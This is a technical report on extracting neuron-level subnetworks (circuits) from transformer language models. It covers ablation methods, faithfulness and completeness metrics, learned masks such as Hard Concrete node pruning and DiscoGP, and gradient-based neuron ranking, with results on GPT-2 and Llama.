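# Neuron-level subnetworks in large language models: how they are extracted, what they have shown, and whether they are real units

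## What a neuron-level subnetwork is and how it is tested

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and gives a score to every possible next token (a word or part of one). It contains many small computing units called neurons. A neuron-level subnetwork is a small set of these neurons that researchers leave running while they switch off the others. If the model still does a particular thing as before, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents", the neurons in the set may be the ones that produce this behavior. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer what a trained network computes.

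For years most researchers avoided neurons because they believed single neurons made little sense, and used either much larger parts of the network or artificial units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenged that belief by showing that roughly a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's choice on a standard test of verb agreement. It is harder to settle whether such a set is a real part of the model or only something the search happened to return. The answer depends on what counts as a neuron, what "switching off" a neuron means, and what the result is compared with.

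### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description that most interpretability work now uses. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then adds further vectors to it, and a last matrix turns the total into one score per possible next token; these scores are the logits. The running total at each token's position is the residual stream. It does no computing of its own. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back:

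stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The attention part of a layer moves information between positions through several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a short vector at every position, takes a weighted average of these vectors over the current and earlier positions, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream.

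The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works at each position separately. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, writes the plain version as

MLP(x) = max(0, xW₁) W₂

and it has three steps. The up projection W₁ turns the stream vector x into a longer vector. A nonlinearity, here max(0, ·), sets every negative number in that vector to zero. The down projection W₂ brings the result back to the length of the stream. In Shazeer's base model the stream has 768 coordinates and the vector in the middle has 3,072, the usual ratio of one to four. Each of those 3,072 middle numbers is the activation of one neuron. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so an account that leaves them out covers a minority of the model.

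Because the down projection is linear, the MLP's output is the sum h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …, where hᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is a fixed vector, the i-th row of W₂. Each neuron only adds a multiple of its own vector to the residual stream. Setting its activation to zero removes that term and leaves the layer's other terms unchanged, which makes neurons easy to remove one at a time.

Newer models use a gated MLP. Shazeer's SwiGLU version is

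MLP(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

where Swish(z) = z·σ(z), with σ the sigmoid function, is a smooth relative of max(0, z), and ⊗ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. In the vocabulary of *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024), W is the gate projection, V the up projection and W₂ the down projection. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families all adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). A neuron's activation in such a layer is the product of the two branches just before the down projection. The product can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so the same neuron can push its vector in either direction, and a description of what "turns it on" has to cover both.

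### What a mask can cover

A mask assigns each unit a number m between 0 and 1. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, write its effect as a blend:

activation used = m × original activation + (1 − m) × replacement

At the end, every m is 0 or 1, and the units with m = 1 make up the subnetwork. *NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023) defines a subnetwork as any subset of a model's weights or neurons, and a circuit as a portion of the model that performs some high-level function. Other papers use the two words loosely, but under these definitions, calling a subnetwork a circuit means claiming that it performs such a function.

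Researchers have put masks on weights, edges, components and neurons, and each choice hides something.

Single weights are the finest units to mask. But a neuron stays active until the mask has removed all of its incoming weights, so a mask that keeps very few weights can still leave almost every neuron in use. Haider and colleagues ran an earlier method, which masks weights and edges together, on three tasks in GPT-2, a small and much-studied model from OpenAI. On two of the tasks, it left at least 99.9% of the MLP units in place.

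An edge is a connection through which one part of the model takes in the output of an earlier part. Edges are the only choice of unit that shows how the parts are connected, but their number grows with the square of the number of parts. In a model with 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP of 3,072 neurons, the 156 heads and MLP layers form about 12,000 pairs, while the 36,864 neurons form about 680 million. Edge methods have therefore mostly treated a whole attention head or a whole MLP layer as one part.

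In this report, "components" means those whole heads and whole MLP layers. The best-known circuit of this kind comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The paper's explanation consists of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Heads may be the right size of unit for a behaviour that consists mostly of moving names around. But whole components are too coarse for studying anything that happens inside an MLP, because keeping one MLP layer keeps thousands of neurons, most of which may have nothing to do with the task.

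A neuron mask identifies individual neurons but not the connections between them. If it covers only MLP neurons, all the attention heads keep running, and their contribution isn't counted in the subnetwork's size. Sizes can also be hard to compare across papers because counting methods differ. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, while a neuron that a mask switches off at every position counts as one.

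### Three things called a neuron

"Neuron" has more than one meaning in this literature. CircuitKIT, the software library that Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, uses the word for three different objects. Its default "MLP neuron" is one coordinate of what the MLP layer reads from and writes to the residual stream, and an MLP layer in the model above has 768 of these. An option switches to the hidden units after the nonlinearity, of which there are 3,072. An "attention neuron" is one channel in the output of one head. Seth and colleagues chose their default because it treats attention and MLP layers the same way and takes less computation, and they acknowledge that most interpretability work uses "neuron" to mean the hidden unit. Haider and colleagues use the word for units in both the first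 and second linear layers of the MLP.

From here on, "neuron" means a hidden unit after the nonlinearity and before the down projection, and "output dimension" means a coordinate of a layer's output.

When Arora and colleagues built circuits for verb agreement in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, those made of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than those made of MLP output dimensions. Earlier comparisons had used the output dimensions as their "neurons", which probably explains much of the neuron's poor reputation.

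### Why a hidden unit might be a natural unit

They attribute the gap to hidden units forming a privileged basis. A basis is a set of axes used to give a vector's coordinates, and it is privileged when something in the architecture makes the network's features more likely to line up with those axes.

In principle, the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning no set of axes that the architecture singles out. One could rotate its axes, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and get a model that computes the same function with different coordinates. This doesn't work in the hidden layer of an MLP, because a nonlinearity such as max(0, x) acts on each coordinate separately, so its result depends on the choice of axes. If two neurons receive the inputs (3, −3), the nonlinearity gives (3, 0). If the axes are first rotated by 45 degrees, the inputs become (4.24,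 0), the nonlinearity leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −3). According to Elhage and colleagues (2021), only tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations have a privileged basis in a transformer, which excludes the channels inside an attention head.

In trained models, an output dimension is not quite an arbitrary direction in the residual stream. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates took extreme values, which should not happen if the axes were arbitrary. They ruled out layer normalisation as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding error, and suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*,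 reports that the effect vanished in a 12-million-parameter model trained with plain gradient descent. However, models that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained with random rotations in the stream performed as well as normal ones, so the alignment with the axes appears to be a side effect of training that models don't need.

### Why it might not be

A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask what a single neuron stands for, but it doesn't guarantee an answer. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* collects the evidence, including a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which neurons of a small language model responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each.

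The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into a layer with fewer dimensions than features and then recover it. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were nearly always present kept only the two most important. When each feature was present only rarely, the network stored more of them, in directions that were not at right angles, so each feature overlapped slightly with some of the others. Rare features seldom occur together, however, and the nonlinearity filters out much of the small interference that remains. A language model has to represent an enormous number of rare things, so it should benefit from storing them in the same way.

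Polysemanticity and superposition are different. If two features lie diagonally across two neurons, both neurons are polysemantic, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Superposition can also occur in a word embedding, which has no neurons and whose axes have no meaning.

If a feature is spread over forty neurons, the mask must keep all forty, even though each neuron also has other functions. This makes the subnetwork larger, and removing it damages behaviour unrelated to the task. That is the argument for replacing neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary. However, the same post cites Gurnee and colleagues (2023), who found many polysemantic neurons in the Pythia models but also found that small combinations of them recovered concepts cleanly.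 A set of neurons may therefore be a sensible unit even if the individual neurons are not, and how small the set can be must be measured for each task.

### Three ways to switch a neuron off

Switching a neuron off means putting some other number in place of its activation. Researchers call this ablation, and they use three main replacements.

Zero ablation, the simplest kind, replaces a neuron's activation with 0. But *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that zero has no special meaning as an activation value. A neuron's activation might stay near 2.0 on all text, varying only slightly. Setting it to 0 removes both the variation and a constant that later layers depend on, which can put the model in a state that never occurred in training.

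Mean ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its average over a dataset. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), for instance, averages over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, mean ablation removes only the information that varies across the dataset and keeps whatever is constant. The choice of dataset therefore affects which neurons the test identifies. If every prompt is an English sentence about a war, the neurons that keep the output in English can be set to their averages without any visible loss in performance, so they will not appear in the circuit.

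Interchange ablation replaces a neuron's value with the value it takes on a different input. Some researchers draw that input at random from the dataset and call the method resample ablation. Others pair each prompt with a minimally changed version. Haider and colleagues change 1950 to 1901 in "The war started in 1950 and ended in 19", which removes the reason to prefer numbers above 50. Pairing prompts this way isolates the neurons that respond to the change but misses those that respond to what the two prompts share. For example, swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden will not reveal neurons that respond to political leaders in general.

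The choice can reverse the ranking of extraction methods, as Seth and colleagues note, and researchers still dispute which replacement is right.

### Faithfulness and completeness

To score a subnetwork one first needs a number for the behaviour. The usual one is the logit difference, the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one, for example "are" minus "is" after "The parents". Write m(M) for its average over many prompts in the full model, m(∅) for the average with every unit under study ablated, m(C) for the circuit alone with all other units ablated, and m(C̄) for the reverse, with the circuit ablated and the others running. Arora and colleagues then define

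faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated, 3.65 for the circuit alone, and 0.85 for its complement alone. Faithfulness, the share of the behaviour that the circuit reproduces alone, is (3.65 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.9. Completeness, the share that remains without the circuit, is (0.85 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.1.

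The name "completeness" is misleading because lower values are better, so *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports one minus the value.

Faithfulness and completeness both matter because a model can have more than one route to an answer. If the complement in the example gave 3.5 instead of 0.85, faithfulness would still be 0.9, but completeness would be about 0.86. The circuit would be enough to produce the answer, but the model could do nearly as well without it. Size matters too, since the whole model trivially gets a perfect faithfulness of 1 and completeness of 0. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses all three measures. It adds neurons to a circuit until the circuit meets a threshold on each score, then counts them. For 14 of 15 further prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough for a faithfulness of 0.95, with a median of 12.

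Faithfulness goes above 1 when the ablated units had been pushing the model away from the right answer, and below 0 when the isolated circuit scores the wrong answer higher than the right one. Seth and colleagues also define zero differently, as the full model's score on the changed input, so a 0.9 from their library is not equivalent to a 0.9 from Arora and colleagues.

### Five tests for a real unit

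A high score shows that a set of neurons can produce a behaviour under one kind of ablation. Calling the set a real unit of the model is a stronger claim, and five tests cover most of it: the set should be faithful, specific to its task, describable in words, stable across runs, and absent from a suitable control.

Faithfulness here includes low completeness and small size, measured on prompts not used in the search. A result is stronger evidence if it holds under more than one ablation.

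Specificity has to be measured separately from completeness. A set of neurons that the model needs for all text will score very well on completeness for verb agreement, because without those neurons the model fails at every task. To test specificity, researchers ablate the set and check whether performance drops more on the task it was extracted for than on other tasks.

A description of a circuit in words is useful when it makes a prediction that could fail. In *Sparse Transformer*, the circuit for one story prompt amounts to a rule for predicting a verb of eating when a named character is hungry and went looking for something to do. Forcing the "hunger" neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat", "eating" and "ate" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" more likely, as the rule implies.

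Researchers test stability by repeating the extraction with a different sample of prompts or a different random seed and measuring the overlap. The common measure is intersection over union (IoU), the number of neurons that two subnetworks share divided by the number in either. Two sets of 100 neurons with 50 in common have an IoU of 50/150, or 0.33. Seth and colleagues also compare how the two runs rank all the units, so that the comparison doesn't depend on a cutoff.

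The control is the hardest to get right. CircuitKIT compares a circuit with random sets of the same size and reports how many standard deviations separate them, which is an easy test to pass. If random sets average 0.6 on the logit difference with a standard deviation of 0.1, the circuit above, at 3.65, beats them by about 30 standard deviations, but so would almost any set that a competent search had selected for its score. Haider and colleagues warn that under zero or mean ablation, the search for a mask may learn a new solution to the task that the intact model never uses. A control for that has to repeat the entire search where the claimed mechanism cannot exist, for instance in a copy of the network with randomised weights or on a task with shuffled answers. If the search also finds a small, faithful set there, the original set's faithfulness is not evidence that the model contains the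 claimed mechanism.

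## Learning a mask over neurons

GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons and therefore 2^36,864 possible subnetworks, far too many to try. One option is to train the mask. The model's weights stay frozen, every unit gets one extra number that controls how much of its activation passes through, and gradient descent adjusts those numbers until the model does the task with few units left. But gradient descent requires quantities that change smoothly, and a finished mask contains only zeros and ones. The node-pruning method of Haider and colleagues deals with this problem for individual neurons. This section describes the method in detail because several of its steps affect the size of the circuits it returns.

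### Two runs of the model

The method runs each prompt through the model alongside a corrupted copy. For example, the prompt might mention a war that started in 1950, and the copy might change the year to 1901. The mask applies only to the clean run, where each unit passes on a weighted average of its value in that run and its value in the corrupted run. The mask is the weight on the clean value. If a neuron's value is 2.0 on the clean prompt and 0.4 on the corrupted one, a mask of 0.75 gives 0.75 × 2.0 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 1.6. The next layer computes its values from these averages.

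A "removed" neuron in this scheme still outputs the value it would have if the war had started in 1901, and the kept neurons have to produce the right answer despite this.

Haider and colleagues mask six kinds of unit at once, from whole blocks to single neurons. Each layer of GPT-2 small has masks on the attention block (all the heads together), the MLP block, 12 heads, 768 attention channels, 3,072 "M1 neurons" and 768 "M2 neurons". That makes 4,622 masks per layer and 55,464 in all, one fewer than the number of trainable parameters they report. The count shows that the M2 neurons are output dimensions of the MLP, which the per-layer results list as "MLP Output" out of 768. Only the M1 neurons are neurons in the sense used here. GPT-2's final circuit is the same whether the M1 mask sits just before or just after the nonlinearity, because a neuron that receives its corrupted input also produces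 its corrupted output.

This affects the abstract's main claim, that the method prunes at least 59.8% more neurons than earlier ones. That figure is the gap for M2 on indirect object identification (59.9% against 0.1%), so it refers to output dimensions. The smallest gap for hidden units is 73.6 percentage points.

### A gate that can close completely

An ordinary sigmoid gets close to 0 and 1 but never reaches them. Haider and colleagues instead use the Hard Concrete gate, which Louizos and colleagues devised for pruning networks. Each gate has one trainable number, log α. At every training step the method draws a random u between 0 and 1 and computes

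s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β)

m = min(1, max(0, s(ζ − γ) + γ))

with β = 0.66, γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1. The second line stretches s so that it runs from −0.1 to 1.1, then clips whatever falls outside 0 and 1. Because of the clipping, a gate can be exactly open or exactly shut.

For a gate with log α = 0, a draw of u = 0.5 gives m = 0.5. A draw of 0.9 gives s = 0.965, which stretches to 1.06 and clips to m = 1, and a draw of 0.1 gives m = 0. This gate is shut on 17% of draws, fully open on 17% and partly open on the rest. At log α = −3, it is shut on about 80% of draws and fully open on 1%. Training therefore runs the network with each unit present, absent and partly present, and log α still has a gradient because it enters through a smooth formula.

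The same formula gives the chance that a gate is not shut:

P(m > 0) = σ(log α − β log(−γ/ζ)) = σ(log α + 1.58)

Adding this up over all gates gives the expected number of open ones, a count that gradient descent can reduce.

After training, the method keeps every unit whose log α exceeds −1.58, the point at which the chance of its gate being open passes one half. A unit with log α = 0 is kept (its gate has a 0.83 chance of being open), and one with log α = −3 is removed (0.20). This threshold keeps some units whose gates were usually close to 0. At log α = −1, for example, the median draw is only about 0.12, so the unit passed on mainly its corrupted value during most of training, but the method still sets its mask to 1. When the mask of a head or block is 0, the method also removes every unit inside it, regardless of those units' own gates.

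### What the training rewards

The loss has three parts:

loss = (1 − λ)(KL + margin) + λ × sparsity

The KL term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities and the circuit's, which is zero when the two are identical. The margin term is a penalty that falls to zero once the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong answer's by a set amount. The sparsity term is the expected number of open gates, normalised separately for each size of unit so that thousands of neurons don't outweigh twelve MLP blocks.

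KL rewards a circuit for matching the model's outputs, including its uncertainty, while the margin rewards the right answer even where the model is uncertain. A circuit can therefore score a higher margin than the model it is supposed to explain, so it remains possible that mask training creates solutions that the model doesn't use.

The weight λ sets how strongly the search favors a small circuit. Haider and colleagues choose a value between 0.7 and 0.95 for each task and model after a few trial runs. In GPT-2 the circuits keep working up to about 0.975 and then collapse, while in Llama 3.2 1B the limit is near 0.85. Training makes 500 passes over 150 to 200 prompts. That is a small set for 55,465 trainable numbers, so testing on held-out prompts matters, although these come from the same sentence templates.

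### Results on GPT-2

The comparison covers three tasks. Indirect object identification (IOI) tests whether the model identifies who received something, for example that Kristi gave the mango to Juana. Gendered pronouns tests whether it continues "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". Greater-than tests whether it completes a span of years with an end year later than the start year.

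The three rival methods are Edge Attribution Patching (EAP), Edge Pruning and DiscoGP. EAP scores every edge with gradients and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Edge Pruning learns a mask over edges, and DiscoGP learns masks over edges and individual weights together. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DiscoGP. In the table, "neurons" are hidden units, and accuracy is the share of test prompts on which the circuit scores the right answer above the wrong one.

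| Task | Method | Neurons removed (%) | Edges removed (%) | KL (lower is better) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | EAP | 0 | 96.7 | 2.447 | 0.0 |
| | Edge Pruning | 0 | 94.8 | 0.169 | 95.2 |
| | DiscoGP | 0 | 98.5 | 6.687 | 93.1 |
| | Node pruning | 73.6 | 93.7 | 0.466 | 95.8 |
| Gendered pronouns | EAP | 0 | 93.7 | 0.148 | 90.3 |
| | Edge Pruning | 0 | 98.9 | 0.070 | 98.8 |
| | DiscoGP | 0 | 95.8 | 5.090 | 95.2 |
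| | Node pruning | 91.1 | 94.7 | 0.337 | 98.4 |
| Greater-than | EAP | 0 | 96.0 | 0.086 | 97.1 |
| | Edge Pruning | 0 | 98.8 | 0.044 | 97.0 |
| | DiscoGP | 16.7 | 98.6 | 2.812 | 61.5 |
| | Node pruning | 90.9 | 99.2 | 0.048 | 99.2 |

Node pruning clearly does best on neurons. Its accuracy is the best of the four on two tasks and within half a point of the best on the third. But Edge Pruning has a lower KL on all three tasks, including 0.169 against 0.466 on IOI. With natural logarithms, a KL of 0.466 means that the circuit gives the model's likely tokens, on (geometric) average, about 63% of the probability the full model gives them, compared with 84% for Edge Pruning. Node pruning also removes the smallest share of edges on IOI, though Haider and colleagues counted conservatively, assuming that all the remaining units connect to one another. When they pruned edges as a second step, the share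 removed on IOI rose from 93.4% to 97.1%.

Small differences in accuracy in this table mean little, because the same method's scores on the same tasks differ by as much as five points between two experiments, which is more than most of the gaps between methods. Its circuits score 95.8% on IOI and 98.4% on gendered pronouns in the main comparison, but 98.4% and 93.4% in that second experiment before any edges are removed. Haider and colleagues report steady results over five random seeds, but only for IOI in Llama 3.2 1B.

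They also don't test completeness. The kept units are enough to produce the right answer when the other units are corrupted, but the model might have other ways to produce it.

Node pruning used the least GPU memory of the four methods, and only EAP was faster. Node pruning took 350 seconds and 6.3 gigabytes, compared with 2,756 seconds and 33 gigabytes for Edge Pruning and 2,926 seconds and 18 gigabytes for DiscoGP. EAP took only 21 seconds but used 73 gigabytes, which reflects the implementation more than the method, because it loaded the whole dataset as a single batch.

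### How small the circuits are

The IOI circuit leaves out 73.6% of the neurons, keeping 9,735 of 36,864. The search dropped six of the twelve MLP blocks, and the parent rule removed 18,432 neurons with them, about two thirds of all those removed. In the other six blocks, the circuit keeps 53% of the neurons, so the mask does not locate the computation very precisely within those layers.

The neuron gates remove more neurons on the other two tasks. The gendered-pronouns circuit keeps 3,291 neurons in three blocks, or 36% of those blocks' neurons, and the greater-than circuit keeps 3,366 in six blocks, or 18%. In all three circuits, the output dimensions were harder to remove than the hidden units. The surviving blocks in the IOI circuit keep 80% of their output dimensions. This fits the earlier finding by Arora and colleagues that circuits made of hidden units are much smaller than circuits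 made of output dimensions.

In Meta's Llama models the percentages are similar and the absolute numbers are much larger:

| Model | Task | Heads removed (%) | MLP blocks removed (%) | Neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | IOI | 88.7 | 25.0 | 23,193 of 131,072 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Gendered pronouns | 93.8 | 37.5 | 25,320 of 131,072 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IOI | 91.0 | 28.1 | 93,803 of 458,752 |
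| Llama 3.1 8B | Gendered pronouns | 94.5 | 40.6 | 87,728 of 458,752 |

Haider and colleagues conclude that larger models contain more redundancy and allow equal or stronger pruning. The Llama results support this for attention heads. For neurons, the share removed is almost the same in both models on gendered pronouns (80.7% and 80.9%) and slightly lower in the larger model on IOI (79.6% against 82.3%). The greater-than result for GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 with 48 layers, contradicts the conclusion. The model's circuit keeps 73,189 of 307,200 neurons, or 24%, compared with 9% for the small model's circuit.

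It seems unlikely that choosing a later year needs twenty times as many neurons in a bigger model. The XL circuit also keeps all 25 heads in each of the four attention layers it uses, and about 97% of their channels, so the finer gates removed very little there. The search seems to have stopped at pruning large blocks. The number of neurons a learned mask keeps is at best an upper bound on the number the task needs, and it depends on λ as well as on the model. Arora and colleagues controlled verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B with roughly a hundred neurons. Their task and way of counting are different, but hardly different enough to explain a nearly thousandfold gap.

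### Why the other masks leave neurons in place

The zeros for EAP and Edge Pruning arise because both methods treat an MLP layer as a single node. Haider and colleagues count the layer's neurons as removed only if the whole node is cut off from the rest of the circuit. In GPT-2 small, one surviving path in and one out are enough to keep all 3,072 neurons in a layer, so neurons are rarely counted as removed. For example, the MLP in the seventh layer can receive input from 84 heads, six earlier MLPs and the token embedding, for a total of 91 edges. Edge Pruning removed 94.8% of edges on IOI. If those cuts were random, about five of the 91 edges would survive, and the chance that none did would be under 1%.

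Masks on single weights fail for a similar reason. Each neuron in this model has 768 incoming weights. On IOI, a weight-only mask that Yu and colleagues trained in 2024 kept 1.87% of all weights, or about 14 per neuron on average. If weights were cut at random, a given neuron would have about a one in two million chance of losing all 768. Real masks don't cut at random, but the result was similar for whole components, with 93.6% of the nodes (MLP layers and the parts of attention heads) keeping at least some weights. In Haider and colleagues' comparison, DiscoGP removed neurons only on the greater-than task, where it removed all 6,144 neurons in the last two MLP layers.

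Neither kind of mask is trained with a penalty on the number of neurons it uses. A penalty on weights is the same whether 14 weights are in one neuron or spread over 14 neurons, so the loss must explicitly penalize the number of neurons to keep it small.

### What the surviving units do

Haider and colleagues examined their circuit for IOI in Llama 3.2 1B, which keeps 58 of 512 attention heads, most of them in layers 8 to 11 and in the last two layers. They measured how strongly each head attends to each name at the point of prediction. They also estimated what each head adds to the answer using direct logit attribution, which passes the head's output straight through the model's last matrix and leaves out any effect on later layers.

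Some late heads attend to the correct name and raise its score. Others attend to the repeated name and lower its score, and a few make the right answer less likely. These roles resemble those that Wang, Variengien and colleagues found by hand in GPT-2, which is some evidence that the mask kept parts the model uses. Not all of the assignments are secure, because the paper lists heads 6 and 13 of the last layer once as attending to the repeated name and once as attending to the correct name and lowering its score.

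The same circuit contains 23,193 neurons, and Haider and colleagues do not identify a role for any of them. For the MLPs, they report only which layers stay active. They infer that IOI relies mainly on MLP computation, since several layers in GPT-2 keep thousands of neurons and no attention. The result is compatible with that inference, but it shows only that those neurons' values differ between the clean and corrupted prompts in a way that affects the answer, which will be true of many neurons downstream of a changed name. A test of what a neuron computes would have to predict, for example, which prompts activate it or which tokens it promotes.

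### Masks that need no corrupted prompt

Many behaviours have no natural corrupted version. For these, Seth and colleagues' software library, CircuitKIT, includes IBCircuit, which learns a soft mask from clean prompts alone. Its loss combines a term that preserves task performance with an information-bottleneck term that pushes the mask towards sparsity. It trains for 1,000 epochs by default. IBCircuit works at neuron level by default, and the library's gradient methods can do so as an option. ACDC, a search that deletes edges one at a time, can't, because its edges connect whole components. By default, though, the library's MLP masks cover output dimensions, like Haider and colleagues' M2.

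DiscoGP also doesn't use a corrupted run. Yu and colleagues argue that only zero ablation shows whether a circuit works, because an edge "removed" by mean or interchange ablation still carries most of its information. They compared the vectors that edges carry on normal prompts with those they carry after ablation. On IOI, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was 0.943 under mean ablation and 0.996 under interchange ablation, compared with 0.597 for an unrelated sentence.

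The similarity figures don't establish that. Two prompts that differ in one name should produce nearly identical vectors, and the small difference between them may contain all the information that distinguishes Mary from John. Interchange ablation is meant to replace exactly that difference. The performance results are stronger evidence. ACDC's circuit for IOI scored 51.6% when everything outside it was set to zero, compared with 50% for guessing.

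The choice of ablation may also explain why EAP's accuracy on IOI is 0% in the GPT-2 table but 58.3% in a later paper, *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), at almost the same number of edges. A circuit that fails performs at about chance when the rest of the model is set to zero, but may produce the wrong name every time when the rest carries activations from a corrupted prompt.

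The 2025 paper introduces the word sheaf for a set of weights and edges that still performs the task when everything else is zero. DiscoGP searches for one by giving each weight and each edge a trainable number l and a Gumbel-sigmoid gate:

s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

m = 1 if s > 0.5, otherwise 0

U₁ and U₂ are random draws between 0 and 1, and τ is a temperature. The random term has the same distribution as the one in the Hard Concrete gate. Unlike that gate, the Gumbel-sigmoid gate here rounds s to 0 or 1 during training, and the method uses the straight-through estimator, which computes gradients as if m were still the smooth s. Every training step therefore uses a network in which each unit is either fully kept or fully removed, but the gradient is approximate. The probability of keeping a unit is σ(l), so a unit is more likely to be kept than removed when l is above 0, compared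 with −1.58 for the Hard Concrete gate.

The loss again has three terms. A fidelity term rewards the sheaf for matching the full model's answer, and a sparsity term averages σ(l) over weights and over edges. A completeness term runs the complement of the sheaf and rewards it for favouring none of the possible answers. On IOI the sheaf reached 100% accuracy with 1.79% of the weights and 2.03% of the edges, and on six tests of grammatical agreement accuracy ranged from 95.1% to 99.7%. The complement scored 49.2% on IOI, which is less impressive than it would be for a circuit chosen without the completeness term, because the training optimises the complement to perform poorly.

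Facts were harder to capture than grammar. Averaged over twelve relations such as "capital of" and "native language", the sheaves scored 93% on the facts used in training and 78% on held-out facts. For "capital of", the score fell from 94.6% to 57.7%. Yu and colleagues attribute this to factual knowledge being more dispersed than grammar. The drop also means that part of each mask is specific to the facts it was trained on.

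Yu and colleagues report a KL divergence of 0.020 for DiscoGP on IOI, over 300 times lower than the 6.687 that Haider and colleagues report for the same method. The results probably differ because Yu and colleagues compare probabilities over only the candidate answers, while Haider and colleagues compare them over the whole vocabulary. DiscoGP's loss rewards only the right choice of answer, so the model's other predictions can change without increasing the loss.

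Merging the masks of two agreement tasks gave a network that did both, with accuracies between 80% and 100%. Sheaves for similar tasks overlapped more, though the overlap was always small. Those for agreement with regular and with irregular nouns shared 21% of their edges and under 5% of their weights. These numbers are hard to judge without knowing how much two sheaves for the same task overlap. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) measures that overlap using only DiscoGP's edge masks.

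Yu and colleagues describe the 2025 version as working at neuron level. This refers to the weight masks inside each component, which the 2024 version already had, and there are no gates for individual neurons. In the sheaves for factual recall, MLPs keep many more weights than attention heads do, especially in the lower layers, and most edges in the upper layers run from MLPs to attention heads. This agrees with an existing account in which early MLPs retrieve a fact and later heads carry it to the point of prediction. The evidence is a count of weights and edges in each layer, and the paper doesn't count the surviving neurons or describe any of them.

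## Ranking neurons by their effect on the output

An alternative to learning a mask is to score every neuron by how much it contributes to the answer, keep the k highest-scoring neurons and mean-ablate the rest. This requires no training, while a learned mask needs hundreds of passes over the training prompts. A single ranking also gives circuits of every size, whereas the size of a learned mask depends on how heavily the loss penalises open gates. Arora and colleagues found their small verb-agreement circuits by ranking neurons.

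The most direct way to score a neuron is activation patching, which applies interchange ablation to one neuron at a time. Researchers run the model on "The parents" but replace the neuron's value with the one it has on "The parent". The resulting fall in the logit difference is that neuron's effect. This needs a separate run for each neuron, and Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons at every token position, so in practice researchers estimate all the effects together from gradients.

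### Activation difference times gradient

Let v be a neuron's activation, x the original prompt, x′ the changed one and m the logit difference. The simplest estimate, which researchers call attribution patching, is

score = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

where the gradient ∂m/∂v is the rate at which m changes as v changes. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1.5 on "The parents" and 0.3 on "The parent", and the gradient is 0.4. Its score is (1.5 − 0.3) × 0.4 = 0.48, so patching the neuron should lower the logit difference by about 0.48. One backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron, so scoring the whole model on one pair of prompts takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

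The estimate is exact only when m is linear in v. Suppose m rises by 2 as v goes from 0 to 1, then stays constant. If v is 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the changed one, patching lowers m by 2. But the gradient at v = 4 is zero, so the neuron scores zero and drops out of the ranking.

Integrated gradients (IG) avoids this by averaging the gradient over the whole path from v(x′) to v(x):

score = (v(x) − v(x′)) × average of ∂m/∂v along the path

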